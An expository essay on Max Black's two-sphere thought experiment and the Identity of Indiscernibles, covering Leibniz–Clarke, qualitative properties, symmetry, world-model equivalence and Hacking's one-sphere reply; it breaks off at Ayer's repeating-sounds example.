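# Black's two-sphere universe: one sphere or two, and what becomes of a goal about "this sphere"

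## Likeness, identity and counting

Black's two-sphere universe is a thought experiment in metaphysics about whether two things can be exactly alike and still be two. The philosopher Max Black, who published it in 1952, imagined a universe containing only two iron spheres that match in diameter, colour, temperature and every other quality. Ian Hacking replied in 1975 that it would be equally true to describe the same universe as containing one sphere. If Hacking is right, it is hard to see what fact makes the number two rather than one, or what someone would be asking for if they wanted to protect "this sphere" and cared about no other.

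Part of the difficulty is that the word "same" has two uses. Two drink cans from one production line are the same in the sense that nobody could tell them apart, which is exact likeness. The can on the table now is the same as the can that stood there an hour ago in the sense that there is only one can, which is numerical identity. We count by identity, so a shopkeeper with two cans has two to sell, however alike they are. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *The Identity of Indiscernibles* contrasts *which* objects things are with *how* they are.

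Nobody disputes that identity brings likeness with it. If x and y are one object, then whatever is true of x is true of y, since there is only one thing for it to be true of. Logicians call this the Indiscernibility of Identicals. The disputed principle runs the other way, from likeness to identity, and its name is the Identity of Indiscernibles: if x and y share all their properties, they are one object. In symbols, with F standing for any property:

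∀F(Fx ↔ Fy) → x = y

Equivalently, any two objects differ in some property. Some authors call this principle "Leibniz's Law". An earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Identity of Indiscernibles* notes that others reserve that label for the two principles together.

The German philosopher Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz defended the principle in letters in 1715 and 1716 to Samuel Clarke, an English theologian and ally of Isaac Newton. In *Mr. Leibnitz's Fourth Paper*, Leibniz tells of a gentleman in the garden of Herrenhausen who thought he could find two leaves perfectly alike. Princess Sophia challenged him to find them, and he ran all over the garden without success. The story supports at most the claim that no such pair happens to exist. Leibniz also made the stronger claim that anyone who supposes two indiscernible things has only supposed "the same thing under two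 Names". Because this claim is about what is possible, an imaginary universe can count as evidence against it.

### Which properties count

Whether the principle is true depends on what one counts as a property. A *qualitative* property is one that a speaker can state without naming any particular object. In *Primitive Thisness and Primitive Identity*, Robert Adams (1979) gives the example of being a homeowner, which is qualitative even though it is a relation to a house, because any house will do. Owning the house at 1011 Rose Avenue, Ann Arbor, is not qualitative, because it involves that particular house. Similarly, "being two miles from an iron sphere" is qualitative, but "being two miles from this sphere" is not, because "this" refers to a particular sphere, as a name would.

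Adams admits that the distinction between qualitative and non-qualitative properties is open to suspicion. On his first test, a property is qualitative if a rich enough language could express it without proper names, words built on them (such as "Leibnizian"), pointing words, or descriptions used merely to point. A critic might call that circular. His second approach starts with properties that involve neither identity with a particular individual nor any relation to one, then adds whatever can be built from these with operations such as "not" and "or". If neither definition works, he is prepared to take the notion as basic. The boundary is still in dispute. Byron Simmons argues in *Fundamental Non-Qualitative Properties* that more properties are non-qualitative than philosophers usually suppose.

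*Thisness*, a translation of the medieval term *haecceitas*, is the property of being identical with one particular individual. Leibniz thought that each individual's thisness was a matter of quality, captured by a description so complete that only God could grasp it. Black's puzzle concerns the kind of thisness that Leibniz rejected, which is being one particular object, as something over and above all the object's qualities. People also use the word "this" to convey more than thisness. Adams, crediting the philosopher John Perry, remarks that one can know many facts about Gerald Ford without knowing that the man disappearing over the hill in a golf cart is Ford.

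An *intrinsic* property is, roughly, one that an object has regardless of its relations to anything outside it. Being made of two concentric spheres is intrinsic, although it involves a relation between the object's parts. Being within a light year of a star is qualitative but not intrinsic.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses these distinctions to separate three versions of the Identity of Indiscernibles, each a claim about what must be true.

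| Version | No two objects can share all their... | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Strongest | intrinsic qualitative properties | two cans alike atom for atom, wherever they stand |
| Middle | qualitative properties, relations included | two objects alike in themselves and in how they stand to everything else |
| Weakest | non-trivial properties | two objects alike even in properties such as being next to the Eiffel Tower |

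The version with the fewest properties is the strongest because it leaves objects the fewest ways to differ. It is also the easiest to doubt, since two cans fresh from the factory might match in all those properties, though for all anyone knows one has an extra atom. Adams reserves the name "Identity of Indiscernibles" for the middle version, which is the one Black's spheres challenge. From here on, the name refers to that version unless qualified, and "indiscernible" means sharing every qualitative property, including relations.

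The weakest version needs the word "non-trivial" because the principle has a two-line proof if *every* property counts. The proof starts with any two objects, called Castor and Pollux.

1. Castor has the property of being identical with Castor.
2. If Pollux had that property too, Pollux would be Castor, and there would not be two objects.

So any two objects differ in some property. Adams traces the argument to Whitehead and Russell's *Principia Mathematica*. The argument is sound, but it can't show how many spheres there are, because it assumes that Castor and Pollux are two. The property of being a member of the set {Castor} trivialises the principle in the same way. The property of being next to the Eiffel Tower doesn't trivialise it, because two things that differ in that respect differ in how they are. The weakest version of the principle therefore covers that property.

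The middle version implies that a full account of the qualities of things settles how many things there are. If it is false, two objects can share all their qualities. Adams thinks a refutation of the principle is what a defender of non-qualitative thisness needs, because two indiscernible spheres would have different thisnesses without differing in quality. The encyclopedia entry is more cautious, since Castor and Pollux might differ simply in that one is Castor and the other is Pollux, without either having a special property of being itself. Also, "there are two spheres exactly alike" names no object, so it can belong to a purely qualitative description of a universe, and someone who holds that all facts are qualitative can still count two spheres.

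### Absolute and relational space

An obvious reply is that the spheres are in different places. Whether this helps depends on what places are, which Leibniz and Clarke disagreed about. Clarke defended Newton's *absolute* space, a container that exists independently of the bodies in it. Leibniz, in *Mr. Leibnitz's Third Paper*, held that space is only "an Order of Coexistences", the arrangement of things that exist together. On this *relational* view, there are no places apart from the relations among objects. He argued in part that God would have had no reason to choose between the actual world and one with east and west exchanged.

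In *Dr. Clarke's Third Reply*, Clarke argued that absurd consequences would follow if space were only the order of bodies. If the Earth, Sun and Moon had stood where the remotest stars are, at their present distances from one another, they would have been in the same place as they are now. God could also move the whole material world in a straight line at any speed, and it would never leave its place or undergo a shock when it stopped. Clarke concluded that different places are really distinct "though they be perfectly alike". In his fourth paper, Leibniz accepted the consequence but denied that it was absurd. He argued that two indiscernible states are one state, so the supposed journey would be "a change without any change".

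Physics does not fully support either Leibniz or Clarke. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Absolute and Relational Space and Motion* explains that Newton's own laws make absolute velocity undetectable, just as nobody in a closed cabin can tell whether a ship is in harbour or sailing smoothly. Rotation, by contrast, has a detectable effect. When a bucket of water spins, the water's surface becomes hollow once the water turns along with the bucket and is at rest relative to its sides. Motion relative to the nearest bodies therefore cannot explain the hollow. Clarke's sudden stop is a weaker example than the bucket, because if every body slowed down equally and at once, no distance between bodies would change. Leibniz's physics was not entirely relational in the simple sense either, since he also held that the force in a moving body is real.

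If space is absolute, the two spheres are in different places, but that is not a qualitative difference between them. Clarke himself held that the places are perfectly alike, and "being at place p" refers to a particular place just as "being next to the Eiffel Tower" refers to a particular tower. A believer in absolute space who distinguishes the spheres by location has therefore moved the question from the thisness of spheres to the thisness of places. A relationist can appeal only to the distance between the spheres.

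### Symmetry

Leibniz's exchange of east and west is a *symmetry*, a rearrangement of objects or places that leaves every qualitative fact unchanged. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Symmetry and Symmetry Breaking* (2003) dates the idea to the seventeenth century, when symmetry came to mean that matching parts of a figure, such as its left and right halves, can be swapped without changing the figure.

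The earlier encyclopedia entry on indiscernibles gives a convenient example of three spheres, A, B and C, that are intrinsically alike. No two of the distances between them are equal: A is 5 units from B and 4 from C, while B is only 3 from C. A rearrangement lets each sphere stand in for another or for itself, and it passes the test if it preserves every distance. Swapping A and B while leaving C alone fails, because A is 4 units from C but its stand-in, B, is 3 units from C. Every other rearrangement also fails, except the one that leaves each sphere where it is. Each sphere also has a qualitative description that fits no other, since A has neighbours at 4 and 5 units, B at 3 and 5, and C at 3 and 4. The spheres are therefore a counterexample to the strongest version of the principle, because they match intrinsically, but not to the middle version.

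If all three spheres are 2 units from one another, all six possible rearrangements preserve the distances. Each sphere has two neighbours at 2 units, and nothing more can be said about any of them in qualitative terms. Only A is 2 units from both B and C, but that description is not qualitative, because it names B and C. Spheres that symmetries exchange form an equivalence class. The unequal triangle has three such classes of one sphere each, and the equal triangle has one class of three. A defender of the middle version must deny that a universe containing only the equal triangle could be a universe of three spheres.

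Black's universe is even smaller. The only rearrangement, other than leaving both spheres in place, is the *swap*, which exchanges them and is a symmetry.

### World models and what they predict

The disagreement between Black and Hacking can also be framed as one between two ways of predicting what an observer would find. A *world model* is a description of possible states and laws from which one can predict observations. The term is common in artificial intelligence, but *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (Physical Intelligence Team at Shanghai AI Laboratory, 2026) reports no consensus on what a world model fundamentally is. Its formal account has a state of the environment that the agent cannot see directly, a rule for how the state changes when the agent acts, and a rule for what the agent perceives in each state. *World Models for Embodied Intelligence* (2026) has a looser definition,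 under which a model must predict how the relevant parts of the environment may evolve but need not turn the result back into observations. Comparing one sphere with two requires the rule for observations.

Peter de Blanc's *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011) describes a corridor with four locations. An agent can step left or right, and a step into an end wall leaves it where it is. It sees only whether it is at the left end, at the right end or at neither, so the two middle locations look alike. A rival model with five locations allows the same three observations. The two models still predict different sequences of observations, because walking from the left end to the right end takes three steps in the first and four in the second.

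Two world models are *empirically equivalent* when they predict the same observations for every observer they allow. For example, one model might contain two exactly similar rooms, where the door out of each leads into the other, and another might contain a single room whose exit leads back in through its own entrance. An agent that can only walk and look will see the same things in both, however long it walks. If the agent can also chalk a mark on the wall, the models are no longer equivalent, because after walking through the next door it will find a clean wall in the two-room model and its own mark in the one-room model.

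The example shows why the definition has to cover possible observations as well as actual ones. *On Empirical Equivalence and Duality* (2020) sets out two standard versions. For W. V. Quine, theories are empirically equivalent if they imply the same observational sentences about the past, present and future, including places and times that nobody can reach. Bas van Fraassen compared structures instead of sentences. On his version, for every situation that one theory allows, the other must allow one whose observable part has the same structure, and vice versa. In Black's universe, a lone observer with a front and a back could have one sphere ahead and the other behind, and the spheres would no longer be indiscernible. They remain indiscernible only if every observer also has an exact replica, or if there are no observers.

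Philosophers disagree about whether two theories that make the same predictions are equivalent. *Theoretical Equivalence in Physics* (2018) reports that many treat matching predictions as necessary for equivalence. Others have treated them as sufficient, on the ground that a theory's only meaningful claims are those that observation can test. On that view, as long as there is no chalk, the one-room and two-room models are the same theory in different words, and the number of rooms is part of the wording. A philosopher who rejects that view can hold that the ring really has two rooms and that the agent will never find out.

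## Black's universe of two spheres

Black's paper, *The Identity of Indiscernibles* (1952), is a dialogue between A, who thinks the principle is obviously true, and B, who thinks it is obviously false. B has the last word, but philosophers still defend several of A's arguments.

### "Identical with a"

A opens with the two-line proof, calling the two things a and b. B objects that "a has the property of being identical with a" means only that a is a, which is a useless tautology that gives no information about a. A then tries the property of being different from b. B grants that "a is different from b" could inform someone who did not know that the two names belonged to two things, but A and B learn nothing from it because they already know what the names stand for.

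A replies that a tautology is still true. B doesn't deny this, but objects that A began by supposing a and b to be different, then redescribed that supposition as a "difference of properties". Without the redescription, the conclusion is that different things are different. A protests that identity and difference are properties, however dull, and that anyone who has shown that grass is green has shown that it is coloured. B answers that this doesn't show that grass has any colour other than green. Similarly, A has shown no difference between a and b beyond their being two.

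B therefore asks for a narrower sense of "property" that excludes identity and difference. B still lets A count relational characteristics, such as being married to Caesar or being at a distance from London. B did not need to concede this much, because both examples name a particular object and so are not qualitative. The concession causes trouble when A later wants to name the spheres.

A next argues that the only way to discover that there are two things is to find a quality or relation that one has and the other lacks. Without such a difference, nobody could verify that there are two, and A takes an unverifiable supposition to be meaningless. If such a supposition had meaning, A argues, seeing only two hands on B would not prove that B had only two. B might have twenty, with nine more indistinguishable from the left hand and nine more indistinguishable from the right. Black's notes quote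 Bertrand Russell making the same argument in 1940, that someone who calls two totally indistinguishable things "really" two seems to say nothing.

### Choosing one of the spheres

In Black's dialogue, the speaker B offers two spheres as a counterexample to the identity of indiscernibles. Each is made of chemically pure iron and is a mile in diameter, and nothing else exists. Every quality and relational characteristic of one would also belong to the other. If this is possible, two things can have all their properties in common.

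The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls Black's argument the most influential one against the principle. The idea was not wholly new, and Black's notes cite C. D. Broad, who had imagined a universe of two bodiless minds alike in every respect. Broad also held that separation in space or time always brings some dissimilarity, which Black's spheres directly challenge.

A says, "Consider one of the spheres, a", and B asks which one. A finds this foolish, since someone told to take any book off a shelf should not ask "Which?" B replies that a person can take a book off a shelf, but nobody can pick out one of two spheres that are alone in space and exactly alike. If a visitor entered the universe, saw a sphere on the left and called it "a", or put a red mark on it, that would be a different universe because it would contain a visitor.

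B says that defining "a" as the sphere a visitor would mark first is like asking someone to consider the first daisy a child would pick from the lawn if a child came along. This description does not distinguish any daisy from the others now. B adds that to name a spider in the garden, one must first catch it or describe it uniquely, and thinking alone does neither. B also compares A to mathematicians who thought the Axiom of Choice would let them choose without a criterion. Under the axiom, every collection of non-empty sets has a function that selects one member from each, but the axiom does not supply a rule for making the selection.

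The last comparison is unfair to A, because choosing from a single pair does not require the Axiom of Choice. Ordinary logic allows a reasoner who knows that there are two spheres to say "let a be one of them". Breckenridge and Magidor, in *Arbitrary Reference*, argue that a name introduced this way refers to an ordinary, particular thing, although we cannot know which. On their view, if Alice sees two bottles on a table and says "Let Jake be an arbitrary bottle on the table", then "Jake" refers to one of the bottles, but nothing about her words, her brain or her surroundings determines which one. They accept the consequence that two worlds could differ only in what a name refers to.

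Haze objects to their account in *A Counterexample to the Breckenridge-Magidor Account of Instantial Reasoning*, using the notion of an object to which nobody refers. If "let O be such an object" made "O" refer to one, that object would no longer qualify. Breckenridge, in *Existential Instantiation, Arbitrary Reference and Supposition*, also came to think that the joint account "cannot be right", and proposed that the name refers only to a supposed thing of the relevant kind.

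Even if the account is correct, it helps A only a little. Someone who reasons from "let a be one of the spheres" may assume about a only what is equally true of the other sphere. A can conclude that a is two miles from another sphere, but so is the other sphere. A was entitled to finish the sentence, and B could have allowed it without weakening B's own position.

Elgin (2025), in *Haeccities and the triviality of the identity of indiscernibles*, turns B's refusal into a general argument. Suppose someone tries to name one of two indiscernible spheres "a". If the name applies to both, it is ambiguous, and the proof from "identical with a" fails because it requires "a" to stand for the same thing in every line. If the name applies to only one, some feature of that sphere must make the name apply to it, so the spheres were not indiscernible. Elgin thinks the most promising reply is that the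 name refers to one sphere for no reason. Even then, one sphere would have the property of being the referent of "a", and the other would lack it.

Elgin also considers two exactly similar observers who stand between the spheres, facing each other. Each says "a is the sphere to my left", and each picks out a different sphere. Elgin argues that the spheres are then discernible, because only one of them is to the left of *me*. That is right if every property counts, but "to the left of me" refers to a particular observer, so it is not qualitative. Each sphere is to the left of one observer and to the right of an exactly similar one, so the spheres still share every qualitative property. An inhabitant of such a universe can therefore use "this sphere" to refer to just one of them, even though no qualitative description distinguishes it from the other.

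### Distance, place and names

A next tries to do without names, arguing that each sphere is at some distance from the other but at no distance from itself, so it has a relation to itself that it does not have to the other. B answers that this is true of both. Each is, say, two miles from the centre of a sphere one mile in diameter, and each is in the same place as itself. A has found a relation that each sphere has to the other and not to itself, but no property that only one of them has. To get such a property, A would have to say which sphere the distance is measured from.

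A then says that the spheres are in different places. B replies that this only means there is a distance between them. A objects that a sphere can be in a certain place without any other sphere existing, so being in different places must mean something more. B asks what it could mean to say that a sphere is in its place, since "Where else could it be?" A asks in return where two spheres could be if not in two places. B admits that A has a point and offers a better argument. In this universe, B says, the only reason for calling the places different is that different things occupy them, so A would have to distinguish the spheres before distinguishing the places.

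B's argument assumes that places do not exist independently of the things in them. Immanuel Kant took a different view in the eighteenth century. In *The Amphiboly of Concepts of Reflection*, an appendix in the *Critique of Pure Reason*, he considers two drops of water with no internal difference in quality or quantity. He holds that seeing them in different places at the same time is enough to count them as two. Kant argued that one part of space can be completely similar and equal to another and still lie outside it, and that the same must be true of whatever occupies those parts. He thought Leibniz's principle applies to things as we think of them through concepts alone, and that Leibniz was wrong to extend it to objects of the senses.

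Kant's drops anticipate Black's spheres, but they make a weaker counterexample. Two drops in our world have different surroundings, so at most they refute the strongest version of the principle. Black avoids this problem by imagining a universe that contains only the spheres. Kant and B also disagree about why there are two things rather than one. Kant thinks it is because they are in different places, whereas B thinks we call the places different only because the spheres are.

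A defender of the principle could instead treat position as a quality. Casullo, in *Particulars, Substrata, and the Identity of Indiscernibles*, describes Russell's view that whatever is at the centre of someone's visual field has a quality of "centrality", independent of its relations to other things in the field. On that view, any two items in one visual field differ in quality. This does not help A with the iron spheres, because nobody is looking at them.

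Next, A imagines a traveller who has named the spheres Castor and Pollux. A thinks the traveller would see that being two miles from Castor is a different property from being two miles from Pollux. B answers that if Castor and Pollux had exactly the same properties, the two phrases would mean the same. This is B's worst argument because, as A points out, many bodies could be two miles from Castor but not from Pollux, and that description would contradict itself if the phrases meant the same.

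B then falls back on the objection that no traveller has visited the universe under discussion, so A is using names that nobody has given. A replies that a traveller's arrival could not create spatial properties, so they must have been there already, even if nobody could name them. B answers, "You can't speak, but you won't be silent," accusing A of insisting on properties while admitting that there is no way to speak of them.

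B can give a better reply by distinguishing qualitative from non-qualitative properties. B can accept that the properties exist, named or not, because they involve particular spheres and so are non-qualitative. They may save the weakest version of the principle, but Castor and Pollux still share every qualitative property.

### The two Napoleons

A now doubts that B is entitled to talk about distance at all, because measuring it requires a ruler or something like it, which would be a third object. A compares this with chess, which requires at least thirty-five things: thirty-two pieces, a board and two players. B replies that the universe can contain as many objects as A likes, as long as it remains symmetrical. B imagines a plane running through all of space, with everything on one side exactly duplicated at an equal distance on the other. In this universe, the Battle of Waterloo happens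 twice, Napoleon surrenders in two places at once, and whenever a man marries, his twin marries his fiancée's twin.

A thinks sensible inhabitants would not believe in the duplicates and would treat the second Napoleon as a mirror image. B says they could walk through the "mirror" and find the water just as wet and the grass just as green. A replies that a walker might arrive back at the starting point, in a space with a different geometry from ours. B suggests the inhabitants would change their minds when the twins first behaved differently. A objects that this would be another universe, and B withdraws the suggestion.

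A raises two problems for the mirrored universe. The first is that a man walking into the plane would meet his twin coming the other way. A asks whether the man's body would have to shrink to nothing and then expand again to preserve the symmetry, which B had not considered. The second is that if one Napoleon has his heart on the left, the other must have his on the right, so the two are not exactly alike. B accepts this but notes that mirrored spheres would still be indistinguishable. Reflection preserves every distance within a body, so B could have replied that the Napoleons differ only if handedness is a quality in addition to those distances.

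Instead, B replaces the plane with a central point. Whatever happens at one place also happens at an equal distance on the opposite side of the centre, and no body can pass through the centre itself. B claims that twins in this universe would be both right-handed or both left-handed. That is true on a flat surface, where moving everything to the opposite side of a point amounts to half a turn. It is false in three dimensions. If the centre has coordinates (0, 0, 0), B's rule pairs each place as follows:

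(x, y, z) → (−x, −y, −z)

This is half a turn about the z-axis combined with a reflection, and the reflection turns a left glove into a right one. The second Napoleon's heart would still be on the wrong side. B needs only the half-turn:

(x, y, z) → (−x, −y, z)

Both Napoleons then have their hearts on the same side. The half-turn doesn't move any point on the z-axis, so B would have to make the whole axis inaccessible, not just the centre. With that correction, the duplicated universe does what B wants, and A's objection about handedness gives no reason to reject the two plain spheres.

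### Verifying that there are two

A returns to verifiability, arguing that a universe in which everything has a twin, whatever its symmetry, is not verifiably different from a corresponding universe without the twins. B replies that A has confused verifying that there are two things with showing that one has a property the other lacks, and that the first does not require the second. In B's examples, the evidence is a property of the whole arrangement. Two similar magnetic poles close together produce a characteristic field, which shows that there are two poles even if nobody can examine them separately. We might detect that there are two distant stars from their combined gravity or from optical interference. B adds that physicists say something similar about the electrons in an atom.

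The iron spheres can illustrate this with ordinary Newtonian gravity. Suppose that their centres are two miles apart and that a small iron ball is somewhere on the plane halfway between them. If the ball is r miles from the midpoint, the spheres pull it towards the midpoint with this fraction of the force that a single body of their combined mass would exert from there:

r³ / (r² + 1)^(3/2)

The fraction is about 35 per cent at one mile and about 98.5 per cent at ten miles, so the ball's motion would show that the mass is not all at the midpoint. Because the ball is equally far from both spheres, it does not give either of them a quality that the other lacks.

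So A is wrong to claim that the only way to discover that there are two things is to find a difference between them. B has shown less about A's other claim, that the universe with twins and the universe without them are not verifiably different, because the calculation assumes ordinary space. In a closed space like the one A's walker would cross, it might not be possible to tell from a field how many spheres there are.

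Calosi and Varzi (2016), in *Back to Black*, continue the dialogue and press A on this claim. They define A's standard to be that x and y are verifiably different only if it is possible to show that one has a property the other lacks. Their B applies the standard to whole universes instead of spheres. A thing of a certain kind is at a distance from a thing of the same kind only in the universe with twins, so A needs a reason for denying that the universes differ. Their A eventually stops trying to find a verifiable difference in such cases and is left denying that there can be two indiscernible things.

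In Black's dialogue, A points out that anyone who approached the two stars would have one on the left and the other on the right. B agrees that the stars are *distinguishable* in the sense that one could come to have a relation to a third object that the other lacked, but says this would require a change in the universe. A complains that nothing unobserved would then be observable, since an observer's arrival always changes the thing observed. B replies that not every observation does this, but that nothing in the two-sphere universe is to the left or right until an observer arrives. Until then, the spheres share all their properties, including the power to enter into different relations with other things.

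A asks whether B might really have twenty hands. B says no, and claims we can verify that there are exactly two without being able to tell them apart, but doesn't say how. If each extra hand had its own weight, we could check by weighing them. If the extra hands sat exactly where the ordinary ones do and added nothing to any measurement, the example of the magnetic poles wouldn't help, because their field depends on there being two of them. A could then fairly ask what the difference between two hands and twenty would be. Michael Della Rocca has since raised a version of this worry that doesn't rely on verifiability. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he argues that if two things could be alike in every quality, nothing would explain why there were two. The argument requires a strong principle that such facts always have explanations, which B can reject.

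### Did B assume the number?

Finally, A objects that B assumed the conclusion, since anyone who begins by describing two spheres as numerically different and qualitatively alike can end by "proving" that such things are possible. B replies that the description is meant to illustrate a possibility, not prove it, just as someone might describe a universe in which everybody is blind to show that it is possible for nothing to be seen. B adds that A had to find a hidden contradiction in the description and has not found one.

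B is right that an example need not prove its own description. Every counterexample involves some stipulation, and A cannot reject this one merely because it conflicts with the principle being tested. Saying that two things share every quality is also not a formal contradiction. Black's notes cite Ludwig Wittgenstein's remark that it makes sense to say that two objects have all their properties in common, even if this is never true.

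The comparison with the blind universe is weaker than B suggests. Both sides agree that a person can be blind, so extending blindness to everyone introduces nothing in dispute, but A and B disagree about whether two things can be exactly alike. Also, philosophers usually take the Identity of Indiscernibles to be a claim about what is metaphysically possible, and a description can be free of contradiction yet metaphysically impossible. "This water contains no oxygen" is not contradictory in form, but many philosophers think that nothing could be water without oxygen. A could likewise say that two indiscernible spheres are impossible even if describing them involves no contradiction.

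B therefore also needs the premise that being able to conceive of the two spheres is good evidence that they are possible. Someone who already accepts Leibniz's system may reject this premise, and *Leibnizian Rejection of Standard Thought Experiments against Identity of Indiscernibles* argues that a world of two exactly similar objects cannot refute the principle from a genuinely Leibnizian point of view. For anyone else, B's example has some force, since the spheres are easy to imagine and A has found nothing wrong with them. But B also assumes that the universe we imagine contains two spheres, and what we picture may not determine whether there are two or one.

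## Hacking's reply: the same facts with one sphere

Ian Hacking argued that imagining a universe like Black's does not settle whether it contains two things or one. His 1975 paper, *The Identity of Indiscernibles*, shares its title with Black's but discusses Kant's two drops of water. Hacking reads Kant as imagining the drops with everything else removed, so the example has the same form as Black's. Most of the argument is an exchange between K, who speaks for Kant, and L, who speaks for Leibniz.

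### Removing everything else

Kant's example starts with two real drops of water on a window pane, and we remove everything else in thought. Hacking allows the removal but asks whether "two drops" correctly describes what remains. He thinks that simply saying so begs the question. Nobody can settle it by looking, because when Hacking looks at his own window he sees a pane, a yew tree and people waiting for a bus along with the drops. A vivid mental picture doesn't help either, since the person who has it must still work out how to describe it.

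Hacking compares the drops with other thought experiments about space and time that he calls "underdetermined", because their details do not force one conclusion. In one, Newton's bucket spins in an otherwise empty universe. Newton thought the water would still climb the sides. The physicist Ernst Mach objected that Newton was applying our laws of nature to the empty universe, where different laws could explain the shape of the water.

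Another example comes from the philosopher Sydney Shoemaker, who imagined three separate worlds whose inhabitants can observe one another. Each world freezes solid for a year at regular intervals. If the intervals are 3, 4 and 5 years, all three worlds are due to freeze together every 60 years, and at those times nobody observes a freeze. The simplest explanation is that everything froze and a year passed in which nothing happened. But someone who thinks time without change is absurd can adopt a more complicated law, under which all three worlds skip their freeze every sixtieth year.

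Hacking concludes that nobody can determine how objects are arranged in space without also considering which laws they obey. Someone free to change the laws can therefore change the arrangement too, as L does throughout the exchange.

### K and L on the two drops

L proposes that the universe left after the removal contains one drop. To test this, L asks for a list of every truth in K's description stated in purely general terms, without naming any particular thing. The list leaves out "There are two drops", because that is the point in dispute. L claims that everything on the list is also true of a universe with one drop, so the one-drop description is complete.

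K replies that L has missed the statement "Every drop is ten diameters from a drop", which is true if there are two drops that far apart and seems false if there is only one.

Hacking concedes that K wins if absolute space exists, since the drops would then occupy different parts of it. But Leibniz used the Identity of Indiscernibles to attack absolute space, so L will not grant it. On the relational view, spatial relations depend partly on which objects exist. K therefore cannot use the distance between the drops to prove that there are two, because that distance presupposes two drops. Hacking adds that absolute space is a large assumption to make for the sake of a second drop. It would also imply that a universe whose drops drift ten yards together differs from one whose drops stay still.

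The rest of the argument depends on this charge of begging the question, and K has an answer. In Black's dialogue, B said that the two spheres were an illustration and not a proof, and K can likewise offer a description without claiming to prove it. If K may stipulate that the drops are round, L needs to explain why K may not also stipulate that they are ten diameters apart. L answers that distance, unlike roundness, presupposes a count of objects. Anyone who rejects that explanation has no reason to accept the one-drop description as complete.

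K next imagines a disembodied observer at a point in space who sees two drops, so K's universe looks different from a universe with one drop. L replies that K has described one drop and "a soul that sees double".

K then supposes that each drop reflects the other, so that "Every drop reflects a drop on its surface" would be true only if there were two drops. L answers that a single drop could reflect itself, with a smaller but exact image on its own surface. This requires an unfamiliar law of perception, but L says it fits the facts as well as K's law does.

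To rule out self-reflection, K fills the universe with radiation and with the aether that nineteenth-century physicists thought carried light. Under the optics of that period, an image forms on one drop only if light reaches it from the other. L replies that laws of nature describe what happens or would happen, so K cannot just announce that the old laws of optics hold in a universe of drops.

L's reply assumes a disputed view of laws. If laws are summaries of events, a universe of drops may contain too few events to make one set of laws correct, but if laws are facts that govern events, K can include them in the description from the start. Even on L's view, K can use the words "would happen". If someone put a small iron ball near Black's spheres, its motion would show that their mass was not all in one place. K can say that this is already true of the two-sphere universe, although it contains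 no ball. L would then need a law under which one sphere pulls the ball from two directions at once, and L can write such a law.

K tries once more to bring in our laws. Suppose that history went on as it actually did until 1860, when everything vanished except two drops of water. K says that the laws after 1860 must be the laws that held before. L replies that if the drops are related to something earlier, such as the eggs that the physicist James Clerk Maxwell ate for breakfast just before the end, their different relations to the eggs will distinguish them. If they are not related to anything earlier, L says, there is no reason to apply the earlier laws to them.

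The first half of the dilemma has a gap. The drops' relations to the eggs distinguish them only if those relations differ, and two drops could be equally far from the same breakfast. But K's example still fails, because for the drops to share every qualitative property, the whole of history before 1860 would have to be symmetrical between them, and our history is not. If K imagines a symmetrical history instead, L can redescribe that history in the same way as the drops.

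### The chessboard and the gloves

K now looks for a more complicated universe. The philosopher P. F. Strawson had imagined one that consists only of a chessboard. In *The Rise of Relationals*, Muller (2015) gives the example of c6 and f3, two white squares that trade places when the board is given a half-turn. According to Muller, Strawson thought that nobody could tell these squares apart by description, and that one could identify either of them only with a word such as "this". Hacking adds that the squares "perceive" one another, and that the board looks the same from matching squares.

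L asks why K describes this as a whole chessboard. It could just as well be half a board, cut along a diagonal, whose squares perceive as if a mirror stood along the cut. The half-board is still symmetrical, so L cuts it again. This leaves a triangle with one edge of the board as its base and the centre of the board as its tip.

Counting the squares shows why L stops at a quarter. Only three rearrangements of the board preserve the pattern of black and white: reflection in either diagonal, and the half-turn. Under these, the 16 squares on the diagonals form 8 matching pairs and the other 48 form 12 matching sets of four, so the board has only 20 kinds of square. The quarter board has one of each kind: 12 whole squares, and 8 half-squares along its sloping sides.

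Hacking thinks the choice between the whole board and the quarter board is a matter of taste. Each goes with its own laws of perception, and he sees no clear way to decide which laws are simpler. He leans towards Strawson's board but says "there is nothing much in it". He also rejects the argument that the whole board is better because it is richer, since Leibniz held that richness comes from variety, not repetition.

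The appeal to simplicity could undermine the claim that both descriptions are equally good. In an earlier paper, *A Leibnizian Space*, Hacking interpreted Leibniz as holding that the actual space is whichever one has the simplest laws. He showed that for some tiny worlds, only one space has the simplest laws. In such a world, Hacking's Leibniz would have a reason to prefer one description. L can therefore treat the count as a matter of taste only where the competing laws are about equally simple.

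The chessboard leads K to ask about gloves. A universe with a matching pair seems to differ from a universe with one glove, because each glove in the pair is a mirror image of the other and cannot be turned to match it. L gives the same answer as before. A glove alone in the world is neither left-handed nor right-handed, because handedness depends on a set of spatial relations. L adds that K cannot assume there are two gloves in order to show that those relations exist.

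### Collisions and repeated sounds

L's descriptions become more awkward when things change. K imagines the two drops moving towards each other, touching, forming a figure eight and merging into one large drop. L can easily say that there is one drop before and after this. To account for the figure eight, L says that the drop suddenly divided, as a cell does, and that the resulting figure then became round. Hacking admits that a collision sounds simpler than a division but says this is because we are more familiar with collisions.

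The two stories differ in volume as well as familiarity. When two equal drops merge, the new drop has twice the volume of either and about 1.26 times the diameter. L starts with only one of the equal drops, so it needs either a law under which water doubles when it divides or a reason to say that the sizes before and after cannot be compared. The second option has some appeal for a relationist, because the universe contains no ruler. It would be harder to argue that the numbers of molecules before and after cannot be compared.

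K now supposes that the drops are green paint, each with a film of red, and uses our physics of fluids to work out how the paints mix. Hacking insists that L can reconstruct this with a physics of fluids that looks strange but is just as simple. He does not write out this physics, so he has not shown that it is as simple as ours.

Hacking then mentions a question that would embarrass Leibniz, who thought everything has a sufficient reason. The question is why the drop divided when it did. K can explain the timing of the collision, because it happened when the two drops reached each other. L has not explained the timing of the division, but could do so if the one-drop description included the length of a path leading from the drop back to itself. That length could shrink as the gap between K's two drops does.

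The question of timing leads Hacking to an example about time from the philosopher A. J. Ayer. Four sounds repeat for ever, with no first and no last:

... A B C D A B C D A ...

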